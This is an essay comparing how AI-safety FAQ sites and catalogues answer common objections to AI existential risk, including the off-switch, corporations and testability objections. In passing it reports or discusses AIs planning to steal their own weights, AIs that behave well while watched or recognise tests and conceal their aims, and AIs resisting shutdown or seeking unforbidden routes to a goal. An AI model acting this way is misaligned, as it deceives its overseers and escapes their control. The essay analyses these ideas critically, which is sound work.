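The off-switch answer has no edit date, but this matters little because its reasoning would have made sense in 2015, and only the footnote about modern language models depends on when someone reads it. Answers about companies and current AI go out of date faster. In December 2025, AISafety.info's *Are Google, OpenAI, etc. aware of the risk?* still stated that "as of 2024" these companies put most of their effort into making AI more capable. That may still have been true, and readers can at least see from the date that nobody has checked the claim lately. The article on experts reported in April 2025 that Altman had said less about the dangers "recently" and that it was unclear how worried he was "now". A reader in late 2026 can't tell which months those words refer to.

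AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety*, the long introduction behind the front page's first link, avoids one of these problems by being vague. In the April 2025 version, the editors write that human-level AI "could happen next decade, or it could happen next year". Nothing in the following eighteen months could have contradicted this. They also write that breakthroughs now come every quarter, but the newest milestones they name in the text are from 2023, when AI passed the bar exam and, in their view, ChatGPT made the Turing test obsolete. These dated examples weaken the claim about speed, more so each year the list stays the same.

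The same introduction illustrates misaligned AI with a boat in a video game that circled to collect power-ups instead of racing. The editors say the consequences of misalignment in current AI are usually manageable and that we can mostly shrug them off. By the end of 2025, MIRI's book website was citing AIs that planned to steal their own weights. That example is more alarming and much closer to what the AI risk argument predicts. A newcomer who read only about the boat would have had a poor idea of what AI was already doing.

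AISafety.info's editors do revise its pages. In October 2024, the site used ChatGPT as its example of an existing system outside its scope. By June 2026, the editors had removed the example and added that many smaller risks are also significant. But checking every page regularly would be a large job. If each article takes two hours to review, reviewing 300 of them once a year would take 600 hours, or fifteen full working weeks, not counting time spent writing new ones.

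The chatbot was supposed to be less affected, because software would periodically fetch new articles. But a reader noted under the announcement that the dataset had not been updated and that the bot had no information on some of the websites on a map of the field kept by AISafety.com, a partner project.

### Reference sites written by machine

Longterm Wiki has almost no human writers. It avoids the shortage by having a language model, Anthropic's Claude, write its pages on AI risks, proposals and organisations. In February 2026 it had 641 pages, about twice as many as AISafety.info. Its maker put the cost of a basic page at $3 to $6 and a nicer one at perhaps $10 to $30. At those prices, the whole site would have cost from about $1,900, which is less than one Stampy fellow earned in a month, to about $19,000.

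It can also be updated to reflect recent news. In February 2026, an announcement on the front page said that an analysis of Anthropic's value now included a funding round from that month.

The maker calls the site early and experimental, and warns that terminology may be inconsistent and that pages may move. Any percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. The pages are somewhat opinionated because they are meant to represent roughly the median view among longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. Sceptics of the AI risk argument therefore have no more say than they do on AISafety.info, and a page may have no human author for them to argue with.

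Longterm Wiki's entry on AISafety.info shows why the warning matters. It rates the site's importance at 62 out of 100 without explaining the number. It also says the site is regularly updated to reflect current research priorities. The copy of the front page stored below that description doesn't support the claim, and the answer that still said "as of 2024" is evidence against it. The wiki's maker suggests having another language model read the wiki and summarise the relevant parts, but a person who does that may never see the stored copy.

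## Which objections got standard answers, and why

Arbital and AISafety.info each have a page on whether corporations are already superintelligent. AISafety.info gives a few sentences to the charge that warnings about extinction serve the companies that issue them, and Arbital's index has nothing on it. Looking up the same eight objections in each collection makes it easier to tell whether such gaps have a common cause.

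### Eight objections in three collections

In the table below, a dedicated reply is a page or entry written to answer the objection. A passing mention is a sentence or two, or a reply to a neighbouring objection. The Arbital column is based on the titles and one-line summaries in *AI alignment*, Arbital's index of pages on that subject, as of May 2025. The AISafety.info column is based on some of the site's 300 articles and an outsider's list of its questions. The contest column covers entries submitted on the forums, some of which may not be among the 80 or so winners. "None found" doesn't prove that no reply exists, since one could be on a page with an unrelated title. "Not checked" marks an objection that the search did not cover.

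| Objection | Arbital | AISafety.info | Contest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can be switched off | Dedicated reply | Dedicated reply | Dedicated reply |
| It is too far away | Passing mention | Passing mention | Dedicated reply |
| An intelligent AI would be moral | Dedicated reply | Dedicated reply | Passing mention |
| Corporations are already superintelligences | Dedicated reply | Dedicated reply | Passing mention |
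| Present harms matter more | None found | Dedicated reply | Dedicated reply |
| Today's models already seem to grasp human values | Passing mention | Passing mention | Passing mention |
| Extinction talk serves the companies | None found | Passing mention | Passing mention |
| The argument cannot be tested | None found | Not checked | Passing mention |

The off-switch objection is the only one with a dedicated reply in all three columns, and Arbital has several pages on it. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes an AI that suspends itself to disk when somebody presses a button and doesn't try to stop anyone from pressing it. The objector assumes that we already have such a machine, but Yudkowsky treats building one as an unsolved problem. Another page explains why moral uncertainty would not stop an AI from resisting shutdown. This is directly relevant to the off-switch game,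 whose hopeful result depends on the machine being unsure what its owner wants.

Robert Miles states the corporations objection fairly in his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* The objection is that companies can reason about the world, outperform individuals at many tasks, and pursue goals that differ from ours, so we already have what people are afraid of. In the contest, the comparison appeared as a reason to worry about AI, described as a faster corporation, rather than as an objection to answer.

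The corporations objection also has the clearest canonical answer. On the AI Impacts blog, a reader quoted the remark that an argument "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations" and replied only with a link to Arbital's page. AISafety.info may end up with the same answer. Its own article says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. In the comments on the article's LessWrong copy, someone from the team called Yudkowsky's Arbital page much more in-depth and said they were thinking of rewriting theirs to summarise it and link to it. Someone, possibly the same commenter, added that a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds might achieve depth or speed that its members lack. Arbital's page answers this only in part, because it argues that no known method combines many people's strategic judgement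 into something reliably better, while the comment was about what might be possible.

The objection about today's models gets an answer written for an older version of it. For years people asked how a machine could be smart enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand a request. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* replies that understanding what people want would not by itself make the machine care. An AI told to eradicate cancer might kill every living thing that could develop it, even though it knew nobody intended this.

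The distinction between understanding and caring is still important. But the cancer example involves a machine that carries out one literal command, while people who raise the objection today are thinking of chatbots, which usually do what the user means. They suspect that training gives a model something like our values along with its knowledge of them. An entry in *$20K in prizes AI safety arguments competition* comes closer to addressing this. It describes more powerful models that know exactly what we want but secretly pursue their own goals. The entry explains the danger well but gives a doubter no reason to expect it.

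There is a similar gap in the usual reply to people who expect an intelligent AI to be moral, which is that an AI could understand morality without caring about it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), a paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, sets out two ways to defend the expectation. One is that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. The other combines moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, with moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is to some extent motivated to do it. Internalists already reject the usual reply, so repeating it will not persuade them.

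### Can anyone test the argument?

The contest entry closest to the objection about testing concedes that AI safety is "speculative and unexplored" and gives this as a reason to explore it. That may persuade somebody choosing a career, but it doesn't help a critic who wants to know what observation would show that the danger isn't real.

The objection is hard to answer because of a problem Arbital calls a context disaster, in which an AI behaves nicely during development and much less nicely once it is smarter. If that can happen, good behaviour now is weak evidence of safety, and a critic may suspect that proponents wouldn't accept any evidence of it.

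A better answer would use odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AI passes a certain test 99% of the time, and that a dangerous one passes 90% of the time because it conceals its aims or has no opportunity to act on them. Each pass multiplies the odds that the AI is dangerous by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so one pass changes little. A failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.01, or 10. Twenty independent passes multiply them by about 0.15, which is substantially reassuring.

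On these numbers the argument is testable, though bad results are stronger evidence than good ones. Good results would give no reassurance if a dangerous AI could recognise every test, because it would then pass as often as a safe one. A proponent who expects this needs other evidence, such as a way to inspect the AI's reasoning, and should be able to say what result would change their mind.

Some arguments for concern are untestable for a different reason. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, Yampolskiy (2021) replies to people who think superintelligence is almost impossible that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, seems to count against them. If the value really is infinite, every probability above zero gives the same infinite product, so evidence that lowered the risk from 10% to one in a billion would not change the conclusion.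 Critics are right to object to this argument, but most of the case for concern does not depend on it.

### A proponent's catalogue of objections

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes AI poses an existential risk. His catalogue sorts 35 objections into six classes: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. It also lists about 25 more for later analysis. Because he drew on earlier lists by Alan Turing, Stuart Russell, Maciej Cegłowski and the risk researcher Seth Baum, the catalogue is a useful check on collections that depend on what volunteers happened to write.

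Five of the eight objections in the table appear in the catalogue in some form, and four of the five have replies:

- To people who would turn the machine off, Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are already AIs of very low capability, and that "just turn it off" may not be a practical solution to them.
- To people who think the danger is too far away, he replies that safety may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, which might also come early.
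- To people who expect a superintelligence to be benevolent, he cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.
- To people who think so capable an AI would not make stupid mistakes, he replies that it could be a powerful optimiser with goals unlike ours.
- He describes the view that bias, unemployment and opaque systems should come first, but gives no separate reply to it.

His answer to a related objection is that safe superintelligence could solve all the other existential threats, so money spent on it also helps with those. This may satisfy someone worried about pandemics, but it is a poor answer to someone whose bank refused them credit because of a biased program.

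The catalogue does not list corporations as an objection, which makes it harder to argue that Arbital and AISafety.info wrote about them simply because everybody was asking. It does include an objection similar to the one about testing, that safety work is impossible without a superintelligence to experiment on. Yampolskiy replies that the field has produced many publications, including several of his own. This shows that people can do the work, but not that the work helps predict how a superintelligence would behave.

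The charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies is also missing from the 35, though "hype" and "opportunism" appear in a long list of insults at the start. Yampolskiy himself thinks people whose income depends on AI have a reason to play down the danger, and he compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. Kayser-Bril also uses the tobacco industry as an example, but to argue that AI companies play up the danger. Both could be right, since a company might publicise a distant danger while resisting rules on what it sells today.

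Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, sorts people's first reactions into three kinds. Some deny that the problem is real, some say there are better things to do than solve it, and some offer an instant solution. These categories fit the objections about the off switch, AI risk being far off, and present harms quite well. They have no obvious place for the objections about who benefits from the warning and how anyone could know it is true, which also have the weakest coverage in the table.

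### Two objections from the sceptics' own writings

*List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (Grace, 2022) provides a different check, because most of it is by people who doubt the risk. It has only five items, and Grace describes it as incomplete. Two of the items are a talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel and a podcast interview with him. The others are a talk by Cegłowski, an article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and a debate between Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who argues that the risk is real. The list was also compiled within the community, and it has one of the same gaps, because it includes none of the researchers, such as Emily Bender, who are best known for putting present harms first.

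The collections weaken LeCun's case. Yampolskiy quotes a version from a Facebook post, in which LeCun argues that evolution gave us the desire to control resources and influence other people, and that we have no reason to build such drives into machines. LeCun anticipates the standard reply that the drives will appear anyway as a means to other goals, so that a robot sent for coffee will destroy whatever is in its way. He says engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot, and also "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out the obvious safeguards.

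Yampolskiy replies that LeCun ignores research showing that such drives do appear. AISafety.info cites Russell's coffee line in its answer on the off switch, and Arbital has a page named after it. These all address the part of the argument LeCun had already answered. His remaining point is that engineers would build in obvious safeguards, and a good reply would explain why those might not be enough.

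Arbital has the beginnings of that reply on a page called "Nearest unblocked strategy". The idea is that if you forbid an AI one harmful way of reaching its goal, it will tend to look for the most similar way you have not forbidden. An engineer might stop the coffee robot from knocking people over and find that it now locks the door so that nobody gets in its way. This at least addresses LeCun's point, although he could answer that engineers fix such faults in every product before they sell it. But a sceptic is unlikely to search for a page with that name, and the index lists it under theory instead of objections.

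Hanson expects AI to improve through many innovations spread across many organisations, so that no single project can suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. If he is right, people would have time to notice failures, and other powerful systems could oppose one that misbehaved. Yampolskiy includes a simpler version of this objection, that a slow "soft takeoff" would leave time to prepare. He replies that a fast takeoff is likely and that it is prudent to be ready for the worst case.

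Preparing for the worst case is a good reason to pay for some safety research, but it doesn't show that the worst case is likely. It also doesn't address the other half of Hanson's objection, about how many powerful AIs there would be. Arbital's page on corporations assumes an answer to that question. In its example, a project two months ahead of its nearest rival begins to think so fast that the lead becomes enormous. Hanson doubts that a lead would grow this way. The orthogonality page also left the case of several powerful AIs to be written later, so the subject is missing from two of Arbital's main replies to objections.

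### Which questions contributors take up

The most obvious reason for uneven coverage is that contributors answer the questions people ask. Stampy took its questions from YouTube comments and threads such as *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*. These sources should favour objections that occur to a newcomer within minutes, and the best example is that we could just switch the AI off.

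Contributors also prefer questions they can answer well. Somebody who has read a lot about AI safety can compare a corporation with a superintelligence from that reading alone. To assess whether extinction talk serves AI companies, they would also need to know about lobbying, investment and what executives say in private. A writer who picks from a list of open questions, as Stampy's writers did, will probably skip that one. Arbital was a more extreme case because its main author on AI chose his own subjects. Its index has many pages on shutdown but only a few on politics or business, covering subjects such as arms races.

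The rival explanation is that some objections came up more often or earlier. Timing explains much of Arbital's column. Yudkowsky last updated his shutdown page in February 2017, when no popular chatbot seemed to understand human values and few people outside the field had heard an executive warn of extinction. Timing explains less about AISafety.info, whose editors were still writing about the executives' warnings in April 2025.

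Frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation. Muehlhauser's tags suggest that distance was the most common objection among famous critics, yet it has a dedicated reply in only one of the three columns. Famous critics are not typical newcomers, though. Stampy's team could settle this by counting how often each objection appears among the questions its bot collected and comparing those counts with the number and length of the answers. If hype made up 10% of the questions and 1% of the answers, frequency could not explain which objections got standard answers.

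### What merging leaves out

A collection with 300 articles has to treat similar questions as one. AISafety.info lists "Can't we just stop a misbehaving AI?" and "Could we program an AI to automatically shut down?" as alternative phrasings of its question about the off switch. These proposals differ because a person has to notice the misbehaviour before pressing a button, while an automatic shutdown doesn't depend on anyone noticing. The editors evidently saw the difference, because they have a separate question about an AI that shuts off after a fixed time. But someone who proposes an automatic shutdown triggered by the AI's behaviour may still land on a page about people pressing an off switch.

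Yampolskiy combines objections even more freely towards the end of his catalogue. One line covers putting the machine in a box, giving it laws to follow, raising it like a human baby, and any other suggestion that begins with "just". These proposals have almost nothing in common except that he thinks they are too simple. For example, a box limits what an AI can do, while an upbringing is supposed to change its goals.

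Other readers think Yampolskiy should have merged more. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, on Issa Rice's wiki, says that many of his entries are very similar and that most fit under "safety by default", the view that AI will turn out safe without special effort. That criticism is fair if the aim is a short list, but LeCun and the critic Alexander Kruel, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, would both go under that heading and need different replies. LeCun relies on engineers to add safeguards, while Kruel argues that nobody will buy a new AI unless it is better than its competitors at doing what people mean. Yampolskiy answers Kruel by pointing out that a lot of software on sale is terrible. That is a decent reply to an argument about markets, but it doesn't address LeCun's argument about what careful engineers could do.

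The simplest wording tends to survive because it is the easiest to search for and answer. Another possible explanation is that most people ask the simple version, and a longer page that distinguishes five kinds of off switch would be worse for them. The evidence comes from a few articles, so it shows that merging can lose an argument but not how often it does. Editors could reduce the loss by listing the merged versions at the bottom of a page, with a sentence on how the answer differs for each. The list would also show readers with an unusual version that someone had considered it.

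### How editors decide what deserves a reply

Yampolskiy calls some critics deniers, by analogy with people who deny climate change, and thinks it difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. He says arguments from Cegłowski's talk with names such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus" are too weak to be worth describing, and that luckily other people have addressed them. The catalogue leaves out both the point of "Einstein's Cat" and a possible reply to it. Cegłowski jokes that Einstein couldn't get an unwilling cat into a carrier, to make the point that being much cleverer than another creature doesn't automatically give you control over it. A proponent could reply that people as a whole control cats quite easily.

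He also decides who is qualified to object. He complains that people give weight in AI safety debates to "professional atheists", web developers and psychologists, who lack training in the subject, and he considers most AI researchers the wrong experts because they don't specialise in safety. He compares them to an expert on cement asked where to put a building's emergency exits. He has a point, since people who build a system may not have studied how it fails. But his standard leaves safety researchers as the main judges, and people seldom go into that field unless they already think the danger is real.

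Yampolskiy's reply to the objection that most AI researchers are not worried shows how an editor's sympathies can affect the quality of an answer. He says the objection misrepresents researchers, then adds that their opinion wouldn't matter anyway, because 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it. But earlier in the same paper he cites a broad consensus, and open letters signed by thousands of leading practitioners, as support for taking the risk seriously. If he counts expert opinion as evidence for the risk, he should also count it when experts disagree.

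A contest entrant handled the same objection better by quoting a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. It found that 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority and 12% wanted less, and that half gave at least a 5% chance that the long-term effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad. These figures give a sceptic something definite to dispute, for example by asking who responded.

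Editors may leave out an argument because it is bad, and nobody has time to answer everything. Yampolskiy says that the number of objections keeps growing and that including every variant would not be desirable. Editors who sympathise with the conclusion don't always neglect the other side. Less than four weeks after posting the bibliography, Grace published her own list of holes in the basic argument, although she belongs to the same community. One difference is that she set out to find holes, while Yampolskiy's stated aim was to reduce scepticism, at least among AI researchers. An editor's purpose seems to matter at least as much as the editor's beliefs.

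### Who votes

In all three projects, the people who judged the replies mostly accepted the AI risk argument already. They gave likes on Arbital and later LessWrong, stamps on Miles's server, and their time as volunteers in the contest. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 100 people vote, of whom 90 accept the argument and 10 doubt it, and an objection has two replies:

- Reply A appeals to 60% of those who accept the argument and 10% of the doubters, for 54 + 1 = 55 votes.
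- Reply B appeals to 50% of those who accept it and 60% of the doubters, for 45 + 6 = 51 votes.

Reply A ranks first, although reply B convinces six times as many of the intended readers. The gap will usually be larger if established members' votes count for more.

However, voting probably explains less of the table than the other causes do. Votes can only raise or lower existing replies, and most of the gaps are objections that nobody answered. Votes did decide which answers Stampy posted on YouTube in 2021, but AISafety.info now relies on reviewers, and staff made the final selection in the contest. Votes affect coverage mostly indirectly, because writers who hope for approval choose subjects that other members like to read about.

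Voters who know the subject may also have good reasons for their preferences. In the example, A could be accurate and B persuasive but wrong. To find out, someone would have to show both replies to doubters and have critics and supporters check the facts separately. None of the three collections ranked its replies this way.

### A collection written by one team

MIRI took a more centralised approach with the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 (MIRI, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, 2025). Printed codes at the end of each chapter link to a page of questions and answers about that chapter. MIRI credits "Mitch, Rob, and the rest of" its communications team with assembling these pages, with help from its governance researchers on a draft treaty. It gives no count of the answers. MIRI's *Resources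 for Introduction* says only that the site has a lot of content and that nobody is meant to read it from end to end.

MIRI's team could plan the site's coverage because it knew which chapter a reader had just finished and what the book had already explained. To avoid repeating the book, the site leaves some questions unanswered. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions that the book answers, including how an AI stuck inside a computer can threaten anyone, and *Resources for Chapter 1* does the same for whether machines can really become smarter than people. These are among the first doubts a newcomer has, and a visitor without the book sees only the questions. Readers can submit questions that the site has missed, but MIRI decides which to address.

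MIRI's site has dedicated answers to at least two of the eight objections, the off switch and the suspicion that AI leaders are fear-mongering. Its *Resources for Chapter 12* also covers the behaviour and claims of AI companies. So a team committed to one conclusion gave more space to the companies' motives than AISafety.info's volunteers and editors did, which counts against the view that partisan editors avoid awkward questions. Staffing may explain the difference, because an organisation can assign an unpopular question to paid staff, whereas a volunteer project has to wait until someone wants to write about it. But MIRI's site also appeared later than the others, when the fear-mongering charge was familiar to anyone who followed the news, so the timing may explain it just as well.

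More thorough answers have not ended the dispute. A reviewer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes the extensive online resources but still considers the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, and perhaps cannot settle them: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The last is close to Hanson's concern. A few paragraphs can explain why someone might be pessimistic about each question, but people who know the subject well still disagree about all three.

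### What a FAQ is for

People who run these collections can reasonably answer the charge of bias by saying that a FAQ exists to answer newcomers' questions, not to judge a debate. AISafety.info describes its content as introductory. Someone who asks why we can't turn the machine off usually wants to know what people worried about AI would say, and a survey of the literature on both sides would take longer to answer that. Other groups use the site this way too. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a summary of a later article that Yampolskiy co-wrote, covers some objections and refers readers to AISafety.info for the other common ones.

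This is a good defence of a single one-sided answer, as long as readers know which side it takes. It is less convincing as an excuse for a missing or very short answer, because newcomers also ask whether companies profit from the warnings and how anyone could check the warnings. The defence doesn't apply to Yampolskiy, who wrote a research survey and concluded from it what a well-read person must believe.

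A FAQ can also link to opposing views without judging them. In the references for *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, its video about the book, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists MIRI's online resources alongside critiques by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill. It also lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", in which Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the objection about testing. AISafety.info could likewise end each reply with a link to the best statement of the objection by someone who believes it. The reply about the off switch would link to LeCun's article, and the reply about the speed of progress would link to Hanson's side of the debate. The editors would not have to write another answer to either.
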